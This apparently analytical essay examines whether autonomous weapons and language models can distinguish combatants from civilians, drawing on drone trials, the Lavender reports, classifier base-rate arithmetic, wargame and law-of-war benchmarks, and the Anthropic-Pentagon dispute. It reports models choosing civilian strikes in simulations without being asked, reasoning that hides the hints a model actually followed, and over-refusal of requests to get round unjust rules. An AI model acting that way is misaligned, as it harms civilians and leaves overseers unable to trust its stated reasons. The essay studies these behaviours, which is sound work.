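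In September 2026, Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency, announced the results of a trial with the defence ministry. РБК-Украина's report *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* ("The drone finds and destroys the target itself") describes the conditions. A drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Seven companies had up to three attempts each and needed two hits to pass, and six passed. The results are an official claim, and the test was lenient because a guidance module that hit only half the time would have had an even chance of passing.

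More importantly, a hit rate measures whether a drone reaches its target, not whether anyone should have attacked that target. If a pilot mistakes the shepherd for a soldier, the better guidance makes the shepherd several times more likely to die.

Target recognition is more closely related to distinction, but most public figures for it measure range. CSIS reports that the range at which software recognises targets in combat has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre, and that the software can identify infantry as well as tanks and artillery. A commander would also need to know how often it identifies infantry where there are none.

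Sources disagree about whether Ukrainian drones choose their own targets. The CSIS report identified no system on the battlefield that independently found, selected and attacked targets. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes an analyst who says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto military targets as they find them. He says the developers trained the software on thousands of hours of film of Russian equipment. If he is right, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon on the standard definition. Its error rate, which does not seem to be public, matters especially because the Hornet attacks supply vehicles, and civilian lorries also use roads and can look much like military ones.

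Ukrainian specialists are more cautious about autonomy than some of the publicity. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says an operator should guide the drone to the target area before it begins to search, because an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. S. Kate Conroy, who as Devitt co-wrote the proposal for a network on which hospitals could post their positions, similarly warns in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) that learning systems in general can be very unreliable and that people shouldn't believe the defence industry's marketing. But Conroy thinks engineers can make autonomous weapons highly reliable for a narrow range of lawful uses, such as shooting down missiles with a ship's gun.

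### Surrender

A weapon that has identified soldiers correctly still has to detect when they surrender. Sparrow sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do this, since people can, but in 2015 he expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

Part of the difficulty is perception. A machine must recognise that men have dropped their weapons, left cover and raised their hands, which is harder than recognising that they are soldiers. This is the most dated part of Sparrow's argument, because software can now classify actions in drone video with some success. But the 85.7% score was for a set of mostly unrelated actions, and there seems to be no public test that measures the error rate for recognising surrender.

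The other part is context, because the signs of surrender differ between countries and between kinds of unit. Sparrow therefore thinks recognising surrender is ultimately a matter of recognising intentions. A soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's power. He also intends to make this so plain to the enemy that they could not reasonably fail to see it.

A soldier who raises his hands may be pretending to surrender. If a weapon stopped for every raised hand, soldiers could raise their hands whenever it approached and start fighting again when it left. Sparrow accepts that a machine could recognise the deception if they opened fire at once. It would be harder for the machine to judge whether the same men were sincere if they raised their hands a second time.

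A drone usually can't take prisoners, which makes signs of surrender more ambiguous. Sparrow suggests in a note that if no troops come to collect soldiers who surrendered, they may be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Armies might then come to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

Wood's reply, that a machine needs to recognise only clear signs, answers much of the worry about hidden intentions. A weapon that honoured every clear sign, sincere or not, would sometimes let an enemy escape, but it wouldn't kill anyone for being unable to prove that their sign was sincere. An army that kept losing targets this way would be tempted to make the weapon require more evidence of sincerity. The reply is less helpful with unconventional signs, such as the old man's tablecloth.

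Surrender is easier for some machines to recognise. Sparrow reports that a surrendering tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out on top or stands alongside. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag while its crew comes on deck. Sparrow thinks software could plausibly recognise both. Air combat has no agreed way to surrender, so the problem hardly arises there.

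Sparrow also considers having every unit carry a beacon that transmits a surrender signal. Ships and aircraft could carry one fairly easily, but few militias would. Machines would still need to recognise raised hands unless the gesture no longer counted as surrender, in which case a soldier who had lost his beacon could not surrender to a machine. Another option is to attack only troops who are firing, since they plainly haven't surrendered. He expects troops would soon learn to stop firing whenever the weapon was near. That would be useful to the army that sent it, but the weapon could not attack an enemy who was moving into position.

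The time between launch and impact also matters. A heavy torpedo may run for up to 40 minutes, and if the target's crew surrendered in that time, Sparrow would call their deaths a tragedy, not a crime. He says such a weapon is on a "tight leash" because the person who fires it can check for surrender first. He is undecided about weapons on a "long leash", such as an undersea drone that hunts all military ships in a wide area, perhaps for months.

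Larger target sets make the long leash riskier. Suppose the drone could attack any of $n$ ships, and that each has an independent chance $p$ of having surrendered by the time the drone finds it. The chance that at least one has surrendered is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, this probability is 1% for a single ship but 63% for a hundred. If launching the weapon counts as attacking every ship that fits its target profile, as Sparrow thinks it may, the person who launches it is responsible for the larger risk.

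Soldiers do surrender to machines. President Zelenskyy announced in 2026 that Ukrainian drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry, and that the Russians there had surrendered. But this is a government's claim about its own success, and The Decoder points out that "unmanned" doesn't mean "autonomous". If people were watching through the robots' cameras, we can't learn from the episode whether software can recognise surrender.

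### Wounds

A surrendering soldier tries to communicate his surrender, but a wounded soldier may be unable to communicate, so the attacker may have to judge his condition from his body alone.

At the United Nations talks in Geneva in November 2026, the Red Cross raised this problem along with that of surrender. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* quotes its legal adviser Georgia Haines, who fears that autonomous weapons won't distinguish a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender. She says the technology the Red Cross is seeing can't understand contextual signals as a person does, so the risk of misidentification is "incredibly high". Her statement, as reported, includes no error rates, so it is an expert judgement, though a reasonable one about a task for which weapon makers have published no results.

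The medical system in *ATRACT* gives some idea of what the task requires. It uses video to observe posture and movement, and sensors worn on the body to measure heart rate and breathing. An enemy soldier won't be wearing the attacker's sensors, so a weapon would have to work without those measurements.

Engineers could program a weapon to spare anyone who is lying still. The weapon would then need to recognise only stillness, which is much easier to detect than incapacity. This rule would protect many wounded soldiers, but it would also spare some snipers and fail to protect a wounded man who was crawling away.

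### Sorting people by status

The hardest of the four tasks is to determine whether someone is a combatant, a civilian, or a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities. The law does not describe what a civilian looks like, and no public test seems to measure how well a weapon's software distinguishes these groups in realistic combat.

A simulation of drone defence in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) offers a distant comparison. Three small commercial AI models were given pictures of approaching drones and chose how to respond. Each was wrong at least once about whether a drone was civilian or hostile. One model called a civilian drone hostile because of its "clear quadcopter design with propeller guards", a description that fits many harmless drones. The published examples are too few to give an error rate, and newer models might do better. But they illustrate how software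 can give a fluent reason for a classification that the visible features don't support.

Software can also sort people using records instead of pictures. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people.

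Lavender recommended targets to humans, so it was not an autonomous weapon. But according to the officers, humans often spent about twenty seconds checking a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The army disputes this account, saying that it doesn't use AI to identify militants, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

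The officers said that a check of several hundred marked people found the system right about 90% of the time. Those it wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone. One source also said that the training data had counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If so, some of the errors came from the training labels, and the 90% figure would depend on whom the checkers counted as a militant. Outsiders can't verify these figures, but the mistakes are the kinds one would expect from a system that infers membership from associations.

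### Nineteen fighters and 49 civilians

The 90% reported for Lavender is a share of the people it marked. Tests of classifiers often report the share of each group that the classifier gets right instead, and the two figures can differ greatly.

Suppose that 1,000 people live in an area, 20 of them are fighters, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about fighters and 95% of the time about civilians. It flags 19 of the 20 fighters. It also flags 5% of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. Only 19 of the 68 people it flags are fighters, or 28%. If 500 of the 1,000 people were fighters, the same classifier would do far better:

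| | 20 fighters | 500 fighters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fighters flagged | 19 | 475 |
| Civilians flagged | 49 | 25 |
| Share of those flagged who are fighters | 28% | 95% |

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of fighters in the population, $s$ the chance that the classifier flags a fighter, and $f$ the chance that it flags a civilian. Then the share of flagged people who are fighters is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

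The place therefore matters as much as the software. This supports Wood and the lawyers who would restrict where commanders use such weapons. It also undermines any claim that a weapon is "95% accurate" that omits who else was there. An individual civilian, however, faces the same danger in both places, since the classifier flags him 5% of the time in each.

For 95% of the people flagged in the area with 20 fighters to be fighters, the classifier could flag only one civilian by mistake. Its error rate for civilians would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. A second look at the people flagged would raise the share of fighters to 88% if its errors were independent of those on the first, because about 18 fighters and two or three civilians would be flagged both times. But the errors probably won't be independent. If the classifier flags the shepherd because he carries a rifle, it will probably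 flag him again because he will still be carrying it in the next picture.

By the same arithmetic, a system that wrongly marks only a small share of civilians can still put thousands of them on a list of targets. If Lavender did mark 37,000 people and 10% of them were not militants, it wrongly marked 3,700, or about one in 600 of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million inhabitants.

### The same score in another place

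Arkin's governor uses a certainty threshold to handle doubtful cases. A threshold of 0.9 limits mistakes to one in ten only if the scores are calibrated. Calibrated scores match real frequencies, so nine in ten people who score 0.9 are fighters.

Scores that are calibrated in one place may not be in another. Suppose engineers test a classifier on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, and that a certain kind of image is 19 times as common among the fighters. The correct score for that image is 0.95. Now an army takes the weapon to the area where 2% of the people are fighters. The odds that a man who produces this image is a fighter are

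$$19 \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.39$$

which is a probability of 28%. The software still gives him 0.95, so he passes the threshold and the weapon may attack.

Engineers can correct for this if they know what share of the people are fighters. In this example, they would have to raise the threshold from 0.9 to about 0.998. But the commander has to estimate the share, and it can change within an hour. If he thinks that 10% of the people are fighters when only 2% are, he will set the threshold at about 0.988, and a man whose score just reaches it will have a 62% chance of being a fighter instead of the intended 90%.

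The correction also assumes that fighters and civilians each look as they did in the test. In a district where most farmers carry rifles, fighters might be hardly more likely than civilians to be seen with one. Adjusting for the share of fighters wouldn't fix this, because an image of a man with a rifle would no longer be good evidence that he is a fighter.

Weather can also change what a score means. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes choosing a separate threshold for each kind of weather, because with a fixed one, a car's camera misses more vehicles in bad conditions. It also points out that mean average precision, the measure used in the camouflage tests, combines results across many thresholds, so it doesn't directly give the rate of misses or false alarms at the threshold in use.

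In fog, a car should obviously lower its threshold, since braking for a shadow is better than hitting a lorry. A weapon should also lower its threshold when it looks for civilians or white flags, but raise it when it looks for someone to attack. In both cases, its makers would need to know how its scores behave where the army plans to use it. Near the village, they would need a sample of local armed men whose status somebody had already established by other means.

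## Can language models apply the rule?

A sample of local armed men could help engineers correct a classifier's scores, but the sample wouldn't supply general knowledge, such as the fact that shepherds shoot at wolves. Large language models have that kind of knowledge. Developers train these neural networks to predict text, using an enormous amount of writing, and then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Such a model can explain why soldiers may not shoot someone who surrenders and suggest innocent reasons for a man to fire a gun near a patrol, although nobody wrote those reasons into it as rules.

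Moor allowed that a machine might get its ethical knowledge in this way, and he would have judged its competence mainly by how persuasively it justified its decisions. This test seems too easy for language models, because their training rewards answers that people find convincing. A weapon has to choose the right target, and a good explanation is only indirect evidence that it will.

A model might state the rule of distinction correctly but misclassify a case described to it. It might also classify the case correctly and still choose an unlawful attack because its orders or its goal favour one. Multiple-choice questions about the law mainly test whether a model can state the rule. The experiments below require models to do more.

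### Refusing unlawful requests

Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, wrote 322 requests that would breach the 161 rules the Red Cross lists as customary law. One was for ways to disguise combatants as civilians. They sent each request once, with no follow-up, to eight models from late 2024 and early 2025. Three language models then voted on whether each answer was a refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every request, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 98.8%. Mistral Large refused the fewest, 88.8%, and answered the other 36.

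The models differed much more in how often they explained their refusals. OpenAI's o3-mini refused 99% of the requests but explained why in only 8% of cases, compared with 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Mavi and colleagues added an instruction to mention the law where relevant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanation rate rose from 25% to 98%. The model had refused every request without that instruction, so the prompt affected its explanations far more than its refusals.

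This experiment measures whether a model recognises and refuses an openly unlawful request. Real mistakes seldom involve such requests. An officer who wrongly believes that the shepherd is a fighter won't ask for help killing a civilian. Mavi and colleagues also found more failures when requests used technical language or asked for computer code, and a weapon's software would probably receive much of its input in those forms. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls the refusals encouraging but fragile, since nothing guarantees that they will persist over many turns or when a model acts with a lot of autonomy.

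### Choosing targets in a simulated war

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested models in simulated air conflicts that last 14 turns, running 30 simulations with each model. Each simulation has six invented countries, all run by the same model. In each turn, every country chooses three actions from a list of 30 that ranges from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the strikes hit civilian targets: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Five others hit dual-use targets, such as ports and power stations, which serve both civilians and the military.

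| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The action names make clear what each strike would hit, so the models hardly needed to classify anything. The simulations measure whether a model follows the rule while pursuing a country's aims. GPT-4o, which was tested in both experiments, refused nearly every request to help with a war crime, but in about a third of the simulations it chose at least one civilian target without being asked to.

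The models avoided civilian targets most of the time. Each simulation has 252 choices, because six countries make three choices in each of 14 turns. A program that chose at random would order about 42 civilian strikes, or one in every six choices. LLaMA-3.1 ordered one civilian strike in about every 73 choices, and Gemini-2.5 ordered one in every 280. These choices include diplomatic moves, though, so civilian targets made up a larger share of the strikes than of all choices. The dual-use figures are harder to interpret because a strike on a port that carries troops may be lawful.

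Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike a rough casualty figure based on past attacks. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after four turns would have made the models look considerably safer.

Half of the 30 actions were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression. He had no human players for comparison, and he used three publicly available models that nobody had adapted for military work and that are now old by the standards of the field. The experiment shows that a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee lawful choices, but we can't infer from it how often a current model would choose a hospital as a target.

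### Newer models and described cases

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including three commercial ones from early 2026. They wrote 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and removed the names of countries and places. In a typical prompt, the model plays a commander who must draft a plan of action, and the facts may include human shields, a cultural site or soldiers next to a hospital. Experts in military law wrote checklists, which three language models used to judge the plans.

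The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model's plans satisfied. Li and colleagues also recorded how often the models mentioned the constraints, and reran five of the models in a mode that allows lengthy reasoning before answering.

| Model | Constraints respected | Constraints mentioned | Respected in reasoning mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 90.4% | 94.5% |
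| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 84.1% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 82.5% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 75.4% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 30.2% | 42.4% |

These scores reflect both whether a model notices a constraint and whether it obeys it while trying to win. Li and colleagues think that most violations come from a failure to notice, because the models that mention more constraints also break fewer. But those models are also more capable in general, so the correlation doesn't show why any particular plan went wrong. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%. The last two categories, nearly half of all violations, concern distinction or something close to it.

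The exact figures deserve some caution because GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were both tested and used as judges. Li and colleagues also date the tests to January and February 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, so part of that account is probably wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, and there seem to be no comparable public results for them.

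A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing classification alone. Li and colleagues asked five models whether each of 27 plans was lawful and compared their answers with those of human experts. When the models were given the experts' checklists, the answers matched 89% of the time on average. When the models had to rely on their own legal judgement, agreement fell to 71%.

The published error rates imply that 13 of the plans were lawful and 14 unlawful. Without a checklist, Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate of the five models, classified two lawful plans as unlawful and four unlawful plans as lawful. With a checklist, its only errors were two unlawful plans that it classified as lawful. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that hand-written rules can help even a model that has already learned a lot of law from text. They also suggest that such a model may not apply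 the law reliably, even when it is given all the facts in writing.

Battlefield reports are rarely so complete. When Li and colleagues deleted 40% of the sentences in each scenario, Claude Opus 4.6's score for the tactical quality of its plans fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and when they deleted 60%, it fell to 0.52. When they replaced 40% of the facts with contradictory reports, it fell to 0.48. These scores don't measure legality, but the way the models failed matters for distinction. When civilPositions were missing but troop numbers were still visible, models often just compared the numbers. A model that ignores missing information may never apply the legal presumption in favour of civilians.

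A weapon that might lose its radio link would also need to carry its model on board, which favours small models. The three small models that Li and colleagues tested on a laptop respected only 31% to 39% of the constraints, and they frequently approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas with no sign of recognising that these were protected. They took about half a minute per decision, while Li and colleagues set a limit of five seconds for urgent ones.

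### From descriptions to pictures

All of these experiments give the model its facts in words. A description such as "an armed shepherd" already contains most of the classification. The weapon near the village would have to start from a picture, and some language models can now take images as well as text.

*SAMChat* (2025) trains a small model of this kind to distinguish surface-to-air missile sites from civilian areas in satellite images. The researchers collected 318 images of 129 missile sites. They trained the model on 101 military and 200 civilian images, and used another 100 civilian images to check for false alarms. They found many of the civilian images by sampling around city centres, so the model may have learned partly to tell towns from open country. Missile sites are also among the easier cases under the rule because they are military by nature.

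There seems to be no published test of whether a language model can tell from realistic pictures of armed people which of them an army may attack. A model's general knowledge might help it recognize an unusual sign of surrender, such as the old man's tablecloth, but the model could not supply facts missing from the image, such as whether the man with the rifle belongs to a militia.

### Is a language model an explicit ethical agent?

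Arkin's governor stores its rule about hospitals as a record that an engineer can open and read. A language model has no such record, but it can state the rule and apply it to new cases, so its billions of internal numbers must contain information about the rule in some form. If that is enough to count as representing the rule, a capable language model passes the representation test.

Information held in this way can be easy to damage. Engineers often shrink a model by storing its numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues reduced Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits per number to 4, its compliance score fell from 31.0% to 7.5%, even though nobody had deleted a rule. Its score for tactical quality fell proportionally less, from 0.17 to 0.10. By contrast, an engineer who moved the governor to a cheaper computer would expect it to keep all its prohibitions.

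A language model passes the reliance test if people depend on its own judgement to secure compliance, so the result varies with how an army uses the model. If a separate filter blocks attacks on hospitals, the army relies on the filter. If the army relies on the model to judge whether a villager is taking a direct part in hostilities, the model is a candidate for explicit agency, even if it sometimes judges badly. To qualify, it would still have to distinguish permitted acts from forbidden ones, which the small models often failed to do.

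Moor's own contrast between acting from ethics and merely acting according to it is the hardest to apply because it depends on what caused the choice. Every model in *WARBENCH* respected a larger share of the constraints than it mentioned. If the two percentages count the same constraints, each model made some lawful choices without mentioning the law. The law may still have influenced those choices, just as a good soldier may spare a prisoner without citing Article 41, so a lawful choice alone can't show whether a model acted from ethics.

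A model's stated reasons may not show whether it applied the rule. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A weapon's model could likewise write that a man was lawfully targetable because he was aiming a rifle, when it had based the decision on his clothing.

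Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, found another gap between reasons and choices. They asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority or allowed justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with what was wrong with the rule but still declined to help. Pattison and colleagues conclude that refusal is decoupled from the models' capacity to reason about rules. That conclusion may be hasty, because a careful person can think a rule is silly and still not help a stranger break it. Even so, the result is a reason not to predict a model's actions from its moral commentary.

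Legally irrelevant details also seem to influence models. The three commercial models in *WARBENCH* refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused similarly violent scenarios from the former Soviet Union. In Drinkall's simulations, Gemini-2.5 ordered about 1.8 times as many strikes on dual-use targets when the crisis was set in the Middle East as when the same crisis was set in the South China Sea. The location made no clear difference to the number of strikes on civilian targets, so the model may have followed the rule more reliably when targets were plainly civilian.

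Some evidence, however, suggests that the legal reasons a model writes do sometimes affect its choice. Reasoning mode raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and Li and colleagues credit this to models writing out legal checks, such as whether a target is a protected site, before deciding. But the gain could also come from the extra computation, and Li and colleagues did not compare reasoning mode with equally long reasoning about something other than law.

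A better experiment would describe the same man twice, once with his hands raised and once without, and test whether the model's decision and explanation changed together. Changing only the name of the country should change neither. The best language models of 2026 arguably satisfy Moor's looser wording, which requires only that a machine act as if it had principles, at least in cases described to them. Until someone publishes such results, the claim that they act from the rule is much less secure. After an unlawful strike, investigators could treat the governor's report as a record of the rule that operated, but not a language model's explanation.

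### What developers permit, and the Pentagon's answer

Anthropic does not allow its model Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the company argues that today's models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely on their own. It does not object to such weapons in principle, and Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) quotes its statement that they could be "critical for national defense". This puts Anthropic closer to Lucas, who wants machines that are safe and reliable, than to Sparrow, who would object even to a weapon that never misclassified anyone.

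The restriction led to a dispute with the US Department of Defense. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports, but Anthropic refused to permit its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Officials replied that military operations involve ambiguous situations and that limits set by a company could impede a mission, according to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026).

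The department has a point, since it is odd for a private company to decide how a state may fight. But requiring that uses be lawful does not settle the disagreement about weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher, who defend most autonomous weapons, think that one designed to attack people in cities would be unlawful if it couldn't distinguish civilians from combatants. If Anthropic is right about reliability, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would already rule out some of the uses it wants to forbid. The remaining dispute is over who should judge whether the model is reliable enough.

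The argument soon moved to the courts, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* recounts. On 27 February 2026 the administration barred federal contractors from using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate decision to exclude Claude under a broader statute. These rulings concern procurement and free speech, so they aren't evidence of whether a language model can apply the principle of discrimination.

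The appeal does show what worried the department. According to PJ Media, the record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted messages about violence. Officials argued that commanders couldn't be certain it would perform a lawful task when they needed it. Anthropic is also worried about unpredictability, but its concern is that a model might attack when it should hold back. The uneven refusals in *WARBENCH* suggest that the department's concern has some basis.

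Drinkall reports that other developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, removed prohibitions on military use from their policies and that each of the three has contracts with the department. These policy changes and contracts do not amount to permission for fully autonomous weapons, which are a much narrower category than military use.

Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a lawyer, think the companies' red lines set too low a bar (*Testing the Limits*, 2026). They say that the American military used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, where it struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon kept using Claude to support the bombing during the dispute. A ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't cover such uses if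 a person approves each strike.

According to Shoker and Dorsey, the tests developers use to decide whether to release a model do not cover the law of war. They add that a model may score well on a fixed set of questions but behave differently in a headquarters where officers have seconds to check each of thousands of outputs. They would therefore test the model together with its data, its operators, the chain of command and the pace of the work, and would require states to show before deployment that the whole system can comply with the law.

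## How accurate is accurate enough, and how it could be shown

Shoker and Dorsey want states to show, before deployment, that a whole system can comply with the law. To do that, a state has to decide how many mistakes compliance allows. The law of war sets no number, and people who argue about autonomous weapons rely on several standards.

### Better than whom?

Arkin doesn't expect a robot to be perfect, only better than human soldiers. He thinks this is possible partly because a robot feels no anger and doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, even if waiting gets it destroyed.

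The average soldier is a poor benchmark if a few soldiers do most of the harm. Suppose that 95 soldiers in every 100 wrongly shoot one in 1,000 of the civilians they have to judge, and that the other five shoot one in 20. The average is then

$$0.95 \times \frac{1}{1000} + 0.05 \times \frac{1}{20} = 0.00345$$

or about one in 290. A robot that shot one civilian in 300 would beat the average but would be more than three times as dangerous as almost every soldier in the army. The army could also do better without any robots, by removing the five.

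Comparing the robot with a careful, well-trained soldier avoids this problem, but the standard may still be too low. A soldier may die if he waits to see whether a man is reaching for a telephone or a detonator, so we forgive some of the mistakes soldiers make by firing early. If a robot is destroyed while waiting, the army loses only equipment, which is a much weaker excuse for firing early.

The legal standard is what a reasonable attacker would have believed. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. The tribunal asked whether an attacker, in his circumstances and with the information he had, could reasonably believe that his target was a combatant. This standard allows for honest mistakes and applies to one attack at a time. But a commander who launches an autonomous weapon may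 form no belief about the man it shoots. He can only have a belief about the weapon, and that belief is hardly reasonable unless he knows how often the weapon errs in places like the one where he is sending it. So lawyers who prefer this standard need test results as much as Arkin does.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) rejects the search for a low enough error rate for weapons that target people. In its working paper of August 2026, it asks states to prohibit any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. It also wants to restrict the remaining weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank is much less likely to change status than a bus that was carrying troops, which may return to civilian service before the weapon reaches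 it.

Some of the ICRC's reasons don't depend on accuracy in battle. It thinks police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort. It also thinks armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify the weapons. Better image recognition wouldn't reduce either danger, and might make the weapons more attractive.

A ban of this kind is also easier to check than an error rate, because inspectors only need to establish what triggers the weapon. But if Arkin is right, the ban would exclude a machine that killed fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaced. Anyone weighing that drawback needs to know how many civilians soldiers kill by mistake.

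### What soldiers get wrong

Arkin relies heavily on a survey by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team, which questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. In both groups, 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. About one in ten admitted to damaging property or hitting or kicking a noncombatant when it wasn't necessary. 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

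These answers are alarming, and the true figures may be worse, since people tend to understate their own misconduct. But the survey covered one force in one very violent year, and mainly its combat units. Its ethics questions concerned attitudes and deliberate mistreatment, not how often a soldier who meant to obey the rules mistook a shepherd for a fighter. The survey also describes a counter-insurgency, the kind of war from which Arkin would exclude his robots, so it is weak evidence about the soldiers those robots would replace.

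Larry Lewis has studied mistakes more directly, by reviewing many incidents in which American forces harmed civilians. He is an analyst at CNA, the non-profit organisation that runs the US Navy's Center for Naval Analyses. He attributes roughly half of the incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification, in which troops attacked civilians they believed were enemies. In most of the rest, the civilians were near a target the troops had identified correctly.

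The journalist Azmat Khan found a smaller share in the American air war against Islamic State. Her 2021 investigation in the *New York Times* drew on more than 1,300 of the military's reports and on visits to bombed sites. According to the reports, misidentification played a part in only 4% of cases. At the sites Khan visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and those incidents caused nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

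Planned air strikes probably involve fewer snap judgements than patrols and checkpoints, which may explain part of the gap between Khan's figure and Lewis's. The gap between Khan's figure and the military's is more worrying for anyone who wants a human baseline. If nobody visits the site, a dead civilian whom the troops mistook for a fighter may stay recorded as a fighter.

Neither Lewis nor Khan gives an error rate, because both measure a share of the cases that went wrong rather than of all attacks. Suppose that misidentification caused 100 incidents. The error rate would be 5% if the troops carried out 2,000 attacks, but 0.2% if they carried out 50,000. A fair comparison with a machine would also require a count of the civilians whom the troops considered attacking but spared, and armies seldom record those decisions.

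The claim that machines could outperform soldiers is plausible, since soldiers make many mistakes, but nobody has the figures on soldiers' error rates needed to test it. Critics who say that machines make too many errors need the same figures to support their claim.

### The same camera and more time

If the radio link holds, a weapon that works by video could send its pictures to a person in a safe room, who would have the same view, several minutes to decide and a telephone. The alternative to letting the weapon decide is then to let that person decide with the software's help, which may be a better comparison than a soldier under fire.

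Extra time doesn't guarantee a good decision. On 29 August 2021, an American drone followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours. The people watching concluded that the driver, who worked for an American aid organisation, was preparing an attack for Islamic State. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law of war, so in his view the strike met the reasonable-attacker standard.

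Drawing on such cases, Lewis argues in *Redefining Human Control* (2018) that having a person present at the moment of firing does not solve every problem, and that control over the whole process of choosing targets matters more. On that view, software that warned the people watching in Kabul about children near the car might have helped more than a fully autonomous drone or another human observer.

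Soldiers and machines also differ in how their errors are spread. If 1,000 farmers carrying a long-handled tool each meet a different soldier, and each soldier has a 1% chance of mistaking the tool for a rifle, about ten farmers are in danger. Copies of one autonomous weapon might instead mistake only one kind of tool in 100 for a rifle, but do so every time. Their error rate across all kinds of tool would also be 1%. They would threaten no one in most districts, but would threaten all 1,000 farmers in a district where farmers carry that tool.

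Whether this makes the machine worse depends on how quickly someone notices the fault. Engineers who find it can correct every copy, whereas no army can do the same with its soldiers. But the weapons may be out of contact, and the copies could attack many farmers on the same morning. An enemy who finds the fault can also exploit it in every copy at once.

Even a low error rate can also produce many wrongful attacks if the fleet is large. If 500 weapons each encountered 40 civilians a day, one wrongful attack per 1,000 civilians encountered would mean 20 wrongful attacks a day.

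### Three thousand trials without an error

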